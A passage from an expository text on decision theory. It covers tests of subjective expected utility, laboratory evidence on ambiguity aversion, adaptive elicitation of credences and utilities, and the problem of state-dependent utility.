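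A linear program can test for violations without searching through lists of pairs, even when a violation needs a long list that combines payoffs from several states and purchases. The program chooses a non-negative weight for every pair that meets condition 1, so as to maximize the weighted sum of the logarithms of the price ratios. Conditions 2 and 3 become linear equations in the weights, one for each state and one for each purchase. In Andrews's version, the weights add up to at most one, so the maximum is zero if the purchases satisfy SARSEU and positive if they do not. Twenty purchases of claims on three states contain 60 payoffs and at most 1,770 pairs, which a computer can handle easily.

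We can also show that the investor violates SARSEU by pairing the payoffs within each purchase, 5 with 1 and 4 with 3. The product is again 1.2, but the contradiction now concerns her credences. She bought more claims on state 1 than on state 2 when they cost 1.2 times as much, so she must think state 1 at least 1.2 times as likely as state 2. When both claims cost the same, she bought more claims on state 2, so she must think state 2 at least as likely as state 1.

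This argument compares marginal utilities across states, so it would fail if a pound were worth more to her in state 1 than in state 2. The earlier argument would still hold because it only compared payoffs in the same state. Echenique and Saito show that with two states and two purchases, these two kinds of comparison cover everything SARSEU requires. Letting the utility of money depend on the state would not make this investor's choices consistent.

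### Testing without concavity

According to Afriat's theorem, assuming concavity makes no difference to whether some utility function can explain purchases from ordinary budgets, but it does make a difference for SEU. In Echenique and Saito's example, an investor buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). These purchases violate SARSEU, because pairing 8 with 2 in state 1, and 2 with 0 in state 2, gives a product of price ratios of 2. But a credence of one half in each state fits them if payoffs of 0, 2 and 8 have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and utility is almost flat between these payoffs. She could have bought (6, 0) instead of (2, 2), but six pounds are worth barely more to her than two, so (6, 0) has an expected utility of about 0.5, while (2, 2) has 1. When she buys (8, 0), its expected utility is 1.5, which is more than that of (2, 2). A concave function could not be almost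 flat from two pounds to just under eight and then jump at eight.

Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou made this idea a general test in 2020. They list zero and every payoff in the purchases, and consider only the grid of acts that combine these payoffs. With two states, for example, the payoffs 0, 2 and 8 give nine acts. Each chosen act must have at least as high an expected utility as every act on the grid that the investor could have afforded, and a strictly higher expected utility than every act on the grid that cost less than her budget. If some increasing utilities for the listed payoffs satisfy these inequalities, then a continuous and increasing utility function explains her choices among all the acts she could have afforded, including those off the grid.

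Utility can stay almost flat above each listed payoff and then rise steeply just before the next one. Rounding each payoff of an off-grid act down to a listed one then barely lowers the act's expected utility. The rounded act is on the grid and costs less, so the inequalities already guarantee that the chosen act is better.

Even with the grid, no credence function and utility function that increases with money can together explain the choices of the investor who bought (5, 1) and (3, 4). She bought (5, 1) for 7 when (1, 5) would have cost 6.2, so she would have to think state 1 more likely than state 2. But she bought (3, 4) when she could have had (4, 3) for the same money, so she would also have to think state 2 at least as likely as state 1.

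The inequalities in the grid method again contain products of credence and utility. The method is efficient when the probabilities are known, but Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) point out in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that it is computationally hard for subjective expected utility (SEU). Its advantage is that researchers can test a rival theory on the same grid by replacing the expected utility formula with that theory's formula. The inequalities remain linear in the utilities if the theory fixes the weight on each payoff in advance, even when the weights depend on which payoff is largest.

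### Experiments with human subjects

Many of the rival theories respond to an argument Daniel Ellsberg made in 1961. Suppose one bag contains ten orange and ten green chips, and another contains twenty orange and green chips in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known bag, whichever colour wins. A single credence function can't explain this preference, because orange and green in the unknown bag would both need credences below one half, and the two must add up to one. This dislike of unknown odds is called *ambiguity aversion*. Maxmin expected utility explains it by giving the agent a set of credence functions. She values each act at the lowest expected utility it has under any of them.

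Echenique, Imai and Saito tested SEU and maxmin on 127 students in a laboratory and on a panel of American adults. Subjects divided 100 tokens between two events, at exchange rates that varied between questions. In one version the events depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 30 red, yellow and blue chips, and in another on whether a simulated share price would rise, fall or stay about the same. Nobody told the subjects the probabilities. Each version had three states and 20 budgets. In ten of the budgets, one event was state 1 and the other was "state 2 or 3". In the other ten, one event was state 3 and the other was "state 1 or 2". The test is demanding because the same credences have to explain both sets of choices.

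The researchers also tested a weaker theory, *probabilistic sophistication*. According to this theory, an agent has a single credence function and prefers acts with better odds of better payoffs, but need not maximize expected utility. They could only check necessary conditions for it, including one by Larry Epstein that the investor who bought (5, 1) and (3, 4) violates. The panel figures cover the 501 subjects who used a desktop or laptop computer. These are the percentages of subjects who passed each test exactly:

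| | GARP | probabilistic sophistication | SEU | maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| students, share price | 58.3 | 48.0 | 0 | 0 |
| students, coloured chips | 66.9 | 62.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| panel, share price | 44.3 | 39.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Part of the gap between GARP and SEU arises because the researchers tested GARP on each set of ten budgets separately, but SEU on all twenty together. The SEU and maxmin tests also assumed concave utility, so a subject who sometimes sought risk could fail for that reason alone. Still, Echenique and colleagues found that small errors could not account for the failures. Most subjects bought more of a claim when it became cheaper, as SEU predicts, but not consistently enough to satisfy the theory.

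Maxmin ambiguity aversion does not explain the failures either. Echenique and Saito prove that, for two purchases of claims on two states, maxmin explains exactly the same choices as SEU. With more purchases it can explain choices that SEU cannot, but only one subject in the study made such choices.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) extends the grid method to uncertain probabilities, which removes the need to assume concavity. It reanalyses an experiment in which 154 subjects each chose from 50 budgets offering claims on three states. The subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were divided between states 1 and 3.

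In this design, an Ellsberg-type preference can show up in two purchases. Suppose a subject buys (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1). Each purchase costs 11, and the other would have cost 13 at the same prices, so the choices satisfy GARP. But at prices (1, 2, 3), she could have bought (3, 2, 1) for only 10. She must therefore think state 2 is more likely than state 1. She knows that state 2 has probability one third, so her credence in state 1 is below one third. At prices (3, 2, 1), she could have bought (1, 2, 3) for 10, so her credence in state 3 is also below one third. Her credences in states 1 and 3 then add up to less than two thirds, although she knows they should add up to exactly that.

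Only 20 of the 154 subjects (13%) satisfied GARP exactly, and none satisfied SEU. The main SEU test assumed a credence of one third in each state, since the experiment treated states 1 and 3 alike. Dembo and colleagues report that allowing other credences made no material difference. For each theory, they also calculated the largest fraction of each budget at which the choices fit the theory, a score like the CCEI. They compared SEU with probabilistic sophistication and with a *kinked* model, in which the subject weights the worse of her two uncertain payoffs differently from the better one. The broadest theory they tested requires her only to treat states 1 and 3 alike and to respect the known odds.

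| theory | subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| SEU | 28.6% |
| kinked model | 39.6% |
| probabilistic sophistication | 44.8% |
| better of the kinked model and probabilistic sophistication for each subject | 50.0% |
| broadest theory | 68.2% |

The broader theories fit more subjects, but no single one suits everyone. The kinked model gave the higher score for 42.9% of subjects and probabilistic sophistication for 44.8%. The best-fitting kinked models typically put only slightly more weight on the worse payoff than SEU does, so the average subject was mildly averse to ambiguity.

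Unknown probabilities do not seem to be the main reason people violate SEU. The researchers compared these subjects with 168 others from *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), who faced the same kind of budgets but knew that each state had a probability of one third. The two groups had similar distributions of scores for GARP and for expected utility. Many subjects would therefore probably have failed the test for SEU even if they had known the probabilities.

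The original analysis of the 154 subjects looks more favourable to SEU. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) fitted models with specific formulas for utility and could not reject SEU for a majority of subjects. This is compatible with none of them satisfying SEU exactly, because a statistical test can treat small departures as noise. But Dembo and colleagues warn that such estimates may also reflect inconsistency rather than an attitude to ambiguity. The models still yield an estimate of ambiguity aversion for someone whose choices violate GARP, although no utility function of any kind explains her choices.

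## How wide a range of credences and utilities do the choices leave?

If one credence–utility pair explains an agent's choices, others nearly always do too. How much they can differ depends on which options the observer offered. With one uncertain event and three prizes, we can work out the whole identified set by hand.

### Nine acts

Suppose it may rain tomorrow, and the possible prizes are a teapot, a mug and nothing. The agent prefers the teapot to the mug and the mug to nothing, and the value she places on each prize doesn't depend on the weather. We set the utility of getting nothing at 0 and of the teapot at 1, and write v for the utility of the mug and p for her credence in rain. An act gives her one prize if it rains and the same or another prize if it stays dry, so there are nine acts and 36 pairs of acts.

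In 27 of these pairs, one act is at least as good as the other in both kinds of weather and better in one of them. We know her answers to these questions before we ask. In each of the other nine pairs, a "rain act" gives the better prize if it rains, and a "dry act" gives the better prize if it stays dry. She prefers the rain act if

p × (gain from the rain act if it rains) > (1 − p) × (gain from the dry act if it stays dry).

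The gain is v if she gets a mug rather than nothing, 1 − v if she gets a teapot rather than a mug, and 1 if she gets a teapot rather than nothing. So she prefers the rain act if her odds of rain, p/(1 − p), are higher than the ratio of the second gain to the first:

| gain if it rains | gain if dry is v | gain if dry is 1 − v | gain if dry is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | (1 − v)/v | 1/v |
| 1 − v | v/(1 − v) | 1 | 1/(1 − v) |
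| 1 | v | 1 − v | 1 |

The ratio 1 appears three times, so the table contains seven different ratios. Each ratio defines a curve in the unit square of possible pairs (p, v). For very small v, the seven curves are separate and divide the square into eight cells. As v grows, each of the six points where two curves cross adds one cell, and the point in the centre where three cross adds two, for a total of 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 cells. Any two agents in the same cell answer all 36 questions the same way.

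Now take an agent with p = 0.7 and v = 0.4. Her odds of rain are about 2.33, which is more than every ratio in the table except 1/v = 2.5. Three of her answers determine her cell, and the other 33 follow from them:

- She prefers a mug in any weather to a teapot if it stays dry, so v ≥ 1 − p.
- She prefers a teapot if it rains to a mug if it rains and a teapot if it stays dry, so p ≥ pv + (1 − p).
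- She prefers a teapot if it stays dry to a mug if it rains, so 1 − p ≥ pv.

The first of these is the umbrella choice again, with the mug in place of the umbrella. Solving for p gives lower limits of 1 − v and 1/(2 − v) and an upper limit of 1/(1 + v). There is a range of p within these limits only when v is below 0.5. Integrating the gap between them gives an area of 0.021, so her answers rule out about 98% of the square.

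### Joint and separate ranges

Yet her credence in rain may be anything from 0.618 to 1, and the utility of the mug anything from 0 to 0.5. Her cell is a thin, curved strip that crosses much of the square diagonally. Agents at both ends of the strip answer every question as she does. Those at one end are nearly certain of rain and hardly want a mug (for example, p = 0.9 and v = 0.105). Those at the other end think rain about twice as likely as not and value a mug almost half as much as a teapot (for example, p = 0.66 and v = 0.48).

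If we know one of the two numbers, the strip leaves a much narrower range for the other. If p = 0.7, v must lie between 0.30 and 0.43, and if v = 0.4, p must lie between 0.625 and 0.714. Reporting only the separate ranges, p from 0.618 to 1 and v from 0 to 0.5, discards this connection. The rectangle they form covers 19% of the square, about nine times as much as the cell.

Cells of similar size can leave very different ranges. These five agents have different cells, and the remaining eleven cells are mirror images of theirs:

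| agent's p and v | share of the square | range of p | range of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.5 to 0.667 | 0.382 to 0.618 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 2.1% | 0.618 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.55 and 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.5 to 0.618 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | 9.7% | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.382 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 18.9% | 0.667 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first two cells are almost equally large, but the second leaves more than twice as wide a range for each quantity. The last agent is so confident of rain that she picks the rain act every time. Her answers don't restrict v on its own, because what she would get in dry weather never matters enough to change her choice.

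We can still predict some further choices when the range for each quantity is wide. Suppose we offer our original agent either a mug for certain or a teapot if a fair coin lands heads. Every value of v in her cell is below 0.5, so she will choose the coin toss if she thinks the coin is fair. We cannot predict whether she would rather bet on rain or on at least one head in two tosses, which has a probability of 0.75, because her cell contains credences in rain both above and below 0.75.

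### Measuring one quantity first

If each quantity is easy to narrow down once we know the other, we can try to measure them in turn. Frank Ramsey's method starts with utility. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) describes the next step, which finds the credence in an event by treating that credence as a betting rate. If an agent's utility is proportional to money, and she is indifferent between 70 cents for certain and a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.7. If her utility isn't proportional to money, the observer needs an outcome whose utility lies at the right point between those of the two prizes. The method therefore assumes that the available outcomes include a suitable one for every event whose credence we want to measure. In the nine-act example, the only sure outcome between nothing and a teapot is a mug, and comparing a sure mug with a teapot if it rains shows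 only whether p is above or below v.

It might seem that we can't measure utility first without already knowing some probabilities. But the credences can cancel, as they did in the test for SEU. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the two acts in each row:

| first act | second act |
|---|---|
| £16 if it rains, £4 if dry | £9 if it rains, £9 if dry |
| £25 if it rains, £4 if dry | £16 if it rains, £9 if dry |

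In each row, the first act pays £5 less if it stays dry. In the first row, getting £16 rather than £9 if it rains exactly makes up for this, and in the second row, getting £25 rather than £16 does. Therefore

p[u(16) − u(9)] = (1 − p)[u(9) − u(4)] = p[u(25) − u(16)].

Dividing by p shows that the step from £9 to £16 is worth as much to her as the step from £16 to £25, whatever her credence in rain. We can build a scale of equal steps this way.

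*Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013) proposes such a scale as the first of two stages. The second stage finds the agent's odds from the rate at which she trades steps of utility in one event for steps in another. If she is indifferent between £16 in any weather and a bet that pays £25 if it rains and £9 if it is dry, she is willing to give up one step in dry weather for one step in rain, so her credence in rain is one half. The first stage also tests the model. If replacing £4 and £9 with two other amounts changes which steps are equal, no credence and utility can explain her choices.

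Both methods rely on exact indifference. With forced choices, the observer can only find two nearby amounts between which her preference switches. Each step then has a margin of error, which carries into the next step and finally into the credence.

### More prizes and more events

Each new prize adds one unknown utility but many more informative pairs of acts. With one event, there are nine such pairs for three prizes, 36 for four and 100 for five. Suppose we add a jug to the prizes, and our agent with p = 0.7 and v = 0.4 gives it a utility of 0.75. We don't know this number, only that she ranks the jug between the mug and the teapot.

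Write x, y and z for the steps in utility from nothing to the mug, from the mug to the jug and from the jug to the teapot, so that x + y + z = 1, and write r for her odds of rain. Two of her answers give a lower limit on r:

- She prefers a mug if it rains to a jug if it stays dry, so rx > x + y.
- She prefers a jug if it rains to a mug if it rains and a jug if it stays dry, so ry > x + y.

Adding these gives r(x + y) > 2(x + y), so r is above 2 and her credence in rain is above two thirds. Three other answers show that rx < 1, ry < 1 and rz < y + z. The first puts x below 1/r, and the other two together put y + z below 1/(r − 1). Since x + y + z = 1, we get

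1 < 1/r + 1/(r − 1),

which holds only if r is below 2.618. Her credence must therefore lie between 0.667 and 0.724. With three prizes, it could be anything from 0.618 to 1. The range for the mug's utility also shrinks, from between 0 and 0.5 to between 0.293 and 0.445.

We would have learned much less from the jug if the agent had the same utilities but a credence of 0.95 in rain. Her odds would be 19 to 1, and the smallest difference in utility between these prizes is a quarter of the scale, so she would always pick the rain act. To find an upper limit on her credence, we would have to offer her a gain in rain worth less than a nineteenth of what she gives up in dry weather. Adding prizes at random may never produce such a small difference. An observer who suspects an extreme credence can create a small difference deliberately, for instance by offering a teapot with a slightly nicer lid.

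Extra events also add unknowns. Three prizes and three states give 27 acts and 351 pairs of acts, but there are two credences to find instead of one. Extra events help most when the agent regards them as equally likely, as with the coin tosses that illustrated Savage's theorem. Three tosses have eight possible sequences. Our original agent would rather win a teapot if it rains than on any five of these sequences, but would rather win it on six of them than if it rains. Her credence in rain is therefore between 0.625 and 0.75. These choices involve only two prizes, so they don't depend on v.

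Combined with her answers about the nine acts, this raises the lower limit on v from 0 to 0.25. The coins can also measure v directly. She prefers a mug for certain to a teapot on three of the sequences, but not to a teapot on four, so v is between 0.375 and 0.5. This lowers the upper limit on her credence in rain to 0.727. Lotteries with stated probabilities serve the same purpose, provided the agent believes the stated numbers.

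### Choosing questions in the light of earlier answers

With ten tosses, there are 1,024 sequences, and ten well-chosen questions are enough to locate the agent's credence in rain to within 1/1,024. Each question asks her to compare a teapot if it rains with a teapot on some number of the sequences. We start with 512. If she prefers to bet on rain, her credence is at least one half, so we ask about 768 next, and otherwise about 256. Each answer halves the range, so k questions cut it to 1/2ᵏ of its original width. Asking about every number from 1 to 1,023 would be no more precise than these ten questions. If we instead picked ten thresholds at random in advance, the remaining range for an agent with a credence of 0.7 would be about 0.18 wide on average.

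This works because there is always a bet whose probability lies in the middle of the remaining range. Suppose instead that we have only the nine acts and already know that v = 0.4. The seven ratios then correspond to credences of 0.286, 0.375, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.625 and 0.714. Three questions are enough to find which of the eight intervals contains her credence, but the intervals are unequal. If her credence is 0.61, the questions narrow it to between 0.6 and 0.625. If it is 0.9, they narrow it only to between 0.714 and 1, and no other question about the nine acts will narrow it further.

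With v unknown, there are 16 cells, and four well-chosen questions are enough to find the right one. We first offer the agent a choice between a teapot if it rains and a mug for certain, which shows whether p is above v. We then offer a choice between a mug for certain and a teapot if it stays dry, which shows whether p is above 1 − v. Each answer halves the number of cells. Two more questions, which depend on the first two answers, find the right cell among the remaining four. Asking first whether p is above one half would also leave eight cells, but no other question about the nine acts splits those eight evenly. The best ones split them into three and five, so in the worst case we would need five questions.

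Nowak's *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) studies this problem for any finite list of hypotheses that predict yes-or-no answers. He analyses the method of always asking the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. With N hypotheses, no method can guarantee success in fewer than log₂ N questions, and some sets of questions require far more. Suppose an agent is certain that one particular ticket out of 1,024 will win a raffle, and we want to know which. Ten questions are enough if we can offer her a choice between a penny for certain and a bet that pays ten pounds if the winning ticket is in a group we pick. If we can only offer bets on single tickets, we may need 1,023 questions, because each refusal eliminates just one hypothesis.

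Nowak gives a condition under which this cannot happen. Two questions are neighbours if at most k hypotheses, for some small k, predict different answers to them. Suppose a chain of neighbours connects every pair of questions. If most of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes" to one question and "no" to another, the majority must change somewhere along the chain between them. Since each link changes only a few predictions, the split near that point must be almost even, unless few hypotheses remain. His theorem also requires a mix of questions for which no hypothesis predicts the same answer nearly every time. The number of questions needed is then at most a constant times log N. In the most favourable case the theorem covers, it guarantees success within 18 questions for 1,024 hypotheses, compared with the ideal of ten. Bets whose chances of winning can be adjusted in small steps form chains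 of this kind, while the bets on single raffle tickets do not allow an even split.

A utility function has a value at every amount of money, so we also have to decide which value to ask about. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, propose asking about the amount whose utility is least certain. Each question offers a choice between that amount for sure and a lottery between the worst and best amounts. They set the stated probability of winning the best amount so that either answer halves the range of possible utilities for the sure amount.

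Suppose the amounts run from £0 to £100, with utilities of 0 and 1 at the ends. We assume that utility is increasing and concave, and that its slope is never more than twice its average slope. The utility of £50 can then be anything from 0.5 to 1, and no other amount has a wider range, so we first ask whether the agent prefers £50 for certain or a 75% chance of £100. Either answer halves the range at £50, from 1/2 to 1/4. If she takes the £50, no amount has a range wider than 1/4. If she takes the lottery, the ranges at about £33 and £67 are still 1/3.

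Chen and colleagues prove that the possible utility functions converge on the true one as the agent answers more questions. They assume that the agent's utility function stays the same and satisfies conditions like those in the example, including a known limit on its steepness. They know of no such guarantee for the established method that picks the sure amount at random. In their simulations, the new method also narrowed the possibilities much faster.

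The question that eliminates the most pairs is not necessarily the best one for an observer who mainly wants to know the credence. The original umbrella choice eliminated half the square but left every credence strictly between 0 and 1 possible. A choice between betting on rain and betting on dry weather, for the same prize, also eliminates half the square, but it halves the range of credences too.

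### When does the set shrink to a point?

With a fixed and finite list of options, the set eventually stops shrinking. If the observer can keep introducing new options, it may converge to a single preference. Chambers and colleagues prove in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that, for forced choices between pairs, it does so under three main conditions:

1. The options offered must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually ask about every pair of options that she uses.
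2. Every preference under consideration must be *locally strict*. This means that if x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict.
3. The set of preferences under consideration must be closed, so that if a series of them converges, its limit belongs to the set too.

The theorem also needs some technical conditions on the options, which ordinary bundles and lotteries satisfy. Under these conditions, the observer can pick, for each n, any preference in the set that fits the first n choices, and her picks will converge to the same limit whichever ones she makes. If the agent's own preference is in the set, the limit is that preference.

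Forced choices are enough because of local strictness, even though they never show whether the agent was indifferent. If two locally strict preferences differ, the first condition ensures that some question will eventually show the difference, however the agent breaks ties. Without local strictness, complete indifference would fit every possible answer, so no number of choices could rule it out.

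The condition that the set be closed also matters. In Chambers and colleagues' example, the options are numbers from 0 to 1, which we can think of as amounts of money in pounds, and the subject, Bob, always prefers more. The experimenter considers all locally strict preferences and never offers him zero. After any finite number of choices, she has offered some smallest amount. Suppose a utility function is 1 at zero, falls to 0 before this smallest amount, and then rises steadily to 1 at one pound. It fits all of Bob's choices, but implies that he would rather have nothing than 99 pence. As the experimenter offers smaller amounts, she can move the fall closer to zero. Her estimates then converge to a preference on which nothing is at least as good as any amount, and this limit is not locally strict.

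*Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the work, contains a more extreme result. If the experimenter assumes only that preferences are continuous, she can always find a sequence of preferences that converges to complete indifference, even though each one fits every choice observed up to that point. This is possible whatever the subject prefers, and even if she can see when he is indifferent. Yet if she knew his preferences between all the options in the infinite series at once, continuity would determine the rest of his preferences.

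Assuming that the subject prefers more money to less solves this problem. *Preference Identification* shows that when each option pays an amount of money in each state, either the choices eventually rule out every continuous preference that favors more money, or the greatest distance between any two that fit the choices shrinks to zero. The proof does not require transitivity, so it does not depend on SEU being true.

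Even if the preferences converge, the credences and utilities may not. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, give an example in which the observer already knows the preference exactly. In our terms, after n choices she could assign utilities of 1, 1 + 0.4/n and 1 + 1/n to nothing, a mug and a teapot. These utilities represent the same preference for every n, but as n grows they all approach 1, which represents indifference. Fixing the lowest utility at 0 and the highest at 1 prevents this.

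With utilities fixed in this way, *Recovering Utility* proves that an SEU maximizer's credences and utility function can both be recovered when acts pay money or lotteries over money in each state. As the estimated preferences converge, so do the estimated credences and utility function. The proof that some series of finite experiments makes the preferences converge in this setting assumes that better payoffs never make an act worse for her and that the observer can see when she is indifferent, which forced choices do not reveal.

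None of these limit theorems gives the number of questions we need. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* gives a bound on that number for randomly chosen pairs of lotteries with known probabilities, and allows the subject to make mistakes. Suppose there are three prizes and he picks the better lottery at least 60% of the time, however close the two are. The bound on the number of choices needed to get within η of his true utilities then grows as 1/η¹⁶, so halving η multiplies the bound by 65,536. The bound holds for every possible utility function, so a typical subject may need far fewer questions.

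*Recovering Utility* gives a more favourable bound for a different quantity, the sure amount that the subject finds as good as a given act. It assumes that this amount changes gradually with the payoffs and that the class of possible preferences is not too flexible. The error bound then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of choices and d the number of states. Halving it takes 16 times as many choices with two states and 64 times as many with three. A bisecting search can halve a range with a single question, but the figures are not directly comparable because those in *Recovering Utility* cover randomly chosen questions and imperfect answers.

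### Beliefs from purchases of assets

Investors' choices reveal something about both their credences and their utilities, without anyone designing questions for them. In *The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand*, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017) ask what we could learn about an investor if we knew how much she would spend now and how much of each asset she would buy at every combination of prices and incomes in some range. They do not assume we know her utility function, what she thinks the assets might pay, or what other income she expects.

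The investor maximizes the utility of her present spending plus the discounted expected utility of her future spending. Kübler and Polemarchakis show that her asset purchases can identify both her credences and her utility function. They assume that the function is smooth enough that its shape over a small range determines its shape everywhere. The other main condition is that the assets separate the states. Otherwise, her credences could change without changing the value to her of an extra unit of any asset, and she would buy the same assets.

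A real observer sees only finitely many purchases, and Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017) note in their *Supplement to "The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand"* that these never identify the credences exactly. But they prove that if the conditions for identification hold and the candidate values stay within fixed limits, the credences and utilities that fit the purchases converge to the true ones as the observed prices and incomes fill out the range.

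The conditions can fail in quite ordinary cases. Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015), in the working-paper version of *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, describe an investor with logarithmic utility who can buy only one risky asset and has no other future income. Suppose she has income e and buys y units at price q, each of which will pay R(s) in state s. With a discount factor β, her total utility is

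ln(e − qy) + β Σ P(s) ln(R(s)y) = ln(e − qy) + β ln y + β Σ P(s) ln R(s).

Her credences appear only in the last term, which does not depend on how much she buys. She therefore spends the fraction β/(1 + β) of her income on the asset whether she expects it to do well or badly. If she could also buy a safe asset, how she divided her money between the two would depend on her credences, which would then be identifiable as long as the risky asset paid a different amount in each state.

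Adding a safe asset does not help if her utility function is quadratic, because her purchases then depend only on the average payoff and the average squared payoff. Suppose the risky asset will pay £0, £1, £2 or £3. An investor who thinks these equally likely expects an average payoff of 1.5 and an average squared payoff of 3.5. An investor whose credences are 30%, 10%, 40% and 20% expects the same two averages. If the two investors have the same quadratic utility function and income, they will make identical purchases at every price.

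## What would stay open however many choices were observed?

An observer could tell the two quadratic investors apart by offering claims that each pay in only one state, because an investor's demand for each claim would depend on her credence in that state. But to calculate the credence, the observer has to assume that a given payoff is worth the same to the investor whichever state occurs. That assumption may be false if one of the states is an illness or the loss of a job, and no choice between acts can prove it true.

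### Utilities that depend on the state

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.5 in rain and gives each prize the same utility u in any weather. Beth has a credence of 0.8 in rain, and her utility for each prize is 0.625u if it rains and 2.5u if it stays dry. An act that yields x if it rains and y if it stays dry has these scores:

- Ann: 0.5 u(x) + 0.5 u(y)
- Beth: 0.8 × 0.625 u(x) + 0.2 × 2.5 u(y).

Both of Beth's products equal 0.5, so she gives every act the same score as Ann. They would make the same choices even from infinitely many menus.

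If two credence functions P and Q give every state a nonzero probability, we can multiply the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s), and the new utilities combined with Q will fit exactly the choices that the old ones fitted with P. The nine acts and three coin tosses in the last section put the agent's credence in rain between 0.625 and 0.727, but if her utilities may depend on the weather, any credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same answers. Adding a constant to all her utilities for one kind of weather changes the score of every act by the same amount, so her choices also do not show whether she would like it to rain.

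Savage's theorem yields a single credence function only because it considers utilities that are the same in every state. His axioms do require an agent to rank the outcomes in the same order in every state, but Beth does this. She prefers a teapot to a mug and a mug to nothing in any weather, and only the sizes of the differences in utility change with the weather.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem can arise with nothing stranger than two currencies. Suppose a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar at any one of these rates and winning it at another. If dollars have the same value to her in every state, she thinks the three rates equally likely. But 100 yen will buy a dollar at the first rate, 80 cents at the second and 67 cents at the third, so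 she would rather win 100 yen at the first rate than at the others. An observer who assumes that yen have a constant value will therefore infer different credences:

| what has constant value | 100 yen | 125 yen | 150 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| yen | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

If her utility is proportional to money, both rows fit all her choices between bets in either currency. Each row has a utility function that gives one of the currencies the same value in every state. The two currencies cannot both have constant value, because the exchange rate varies from state to state.

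### What choices can show about state-dependence

Choices can sometimes refute the assumption of constant value. Suppose an investor buys claims on rain and on dry weather, listed in that order. She buys (2, 1) at prices (1.5, 1) and (3, 5) at prices (1, 1). If her utility for money is concave and the same in any weather, no credence function fits both purchases, because the first implies that she thinks rain more likely than dry weather and the second implies that she does not.

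But perhaps she needs two pounds for the bus if it rains. Suppose her credence in rain is one half, and each pound adds 1 to her utility, except that the first two pounds add 3 each if it rains. At the first prices, the best way to spend her 4 pounds is to buy two claims on rain and spend the rest on claims on dry weather, which is what she does. At the second prices, she should buy at least two claims on rain and can divide the rest of her 8 pounds as she likes.

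Echenique and Saito have an exact test for explanations of this kind. They prove that purchases pass if and only if concave, increasing utility functions, one for each state, rationalize them. The test resembles SARSEU, but both payoffs in each pair must belong to the same state, so it never compares money in rain with money in dry weather. This investor passes because she buys more of both claims the second time. The larger payoff in every pair therefore belongs to her second purchase, so no list of pairs can contain each purchase as often on the larger side as on the smaller side.

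So if an investor maximizes SEU with concave utilities, and she passes this test but fails SARSEU, her utilities are state-dependent. Passing SARSEU would not show that they are state-independent, because for any constant-value explanation of her purchases, there is another that rescales the utilities and changes the credences, as with Ann and Beth.

### Remedies and their costs

The usual remedy is to pick prizes unrelated to the states. It seems safe to assume that a teapot, unlike an umbrella, is worth as much to someone on a wet day as on a dry one. But the credences are then only as reliable as the observer's judgment about the prizes, and there may be no suitable prize for events such as the agent's own death or bankruptcy.

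The economist Edi Karni, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in the same 1990 paper, consider hypothetical choices in which a lottery decides the state as well as the prize. For example, we could ask Ann and Beth to imagine that a fair coin will settle both:

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| option 1 | rain and a teapot | dry weather and nothing |
| option 2 | rain and nothing | dry weather and a teapot |

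If a teapot has a utility of 1 for Ann and getting nothing has a utility of 0, she is indifferent between the two options. Beth scores option 1 at 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.3125 and option 2 at 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so she prefers option 2. Rain is equally likely in both options, so liking or disliking rain itself doesn't affect the choice. With enough such answers, the observer can find the utilities in each state and then infer the credences from ordinary bets. But a coin toss can't decide the weather, so these choices are hypothetical. Beth has to ignore how likely she thinks rain is, and the observer has to trust that she would really choose what she says she would.

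Jacques Drèze, and later Karni in several papers, looked instead at agents who can influence which state occurs. Suppose a shopkeeper can have a better lock fitted for free, which makes a burglary less likely. Without insurance she wants the lock. If she stops caring about the lock when offered a policy that pays £5,000 after a burglary, then with that policy she must be equally well off with or without a burglary. Suppose she is also indifferent to the lock with a policy that pays £6,200 after a burglary and £1,000 otherwise. Then an extra £1,200 after a burglary is worth as much to her as an extra £1,000 without one. Together these amounts form a prize of constant value, which the observer can use to measure her credence in a burglary. This method uses real choices, but it applies only to events the agent can influence, and only if she has no other reason to want or avoid the lock. It also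 relies on indifference, which forced choices can only approximate.

### Other rules, other beliefs

The factors 0.625 and 2.5 could be part of how an agent weighs outcomes rather than how much she values them. Suppose Carol has a credence of 0.8 in rain, like Beth, and utilities that don't depend on the weather, like Ann's. When she adds up her credence-weighted utilities, she multiplies those for rain by 0.625 and those for dry weather by 2.5. Like Beth, Carol makes the same choices as Ann, but she does not maximize SEU.

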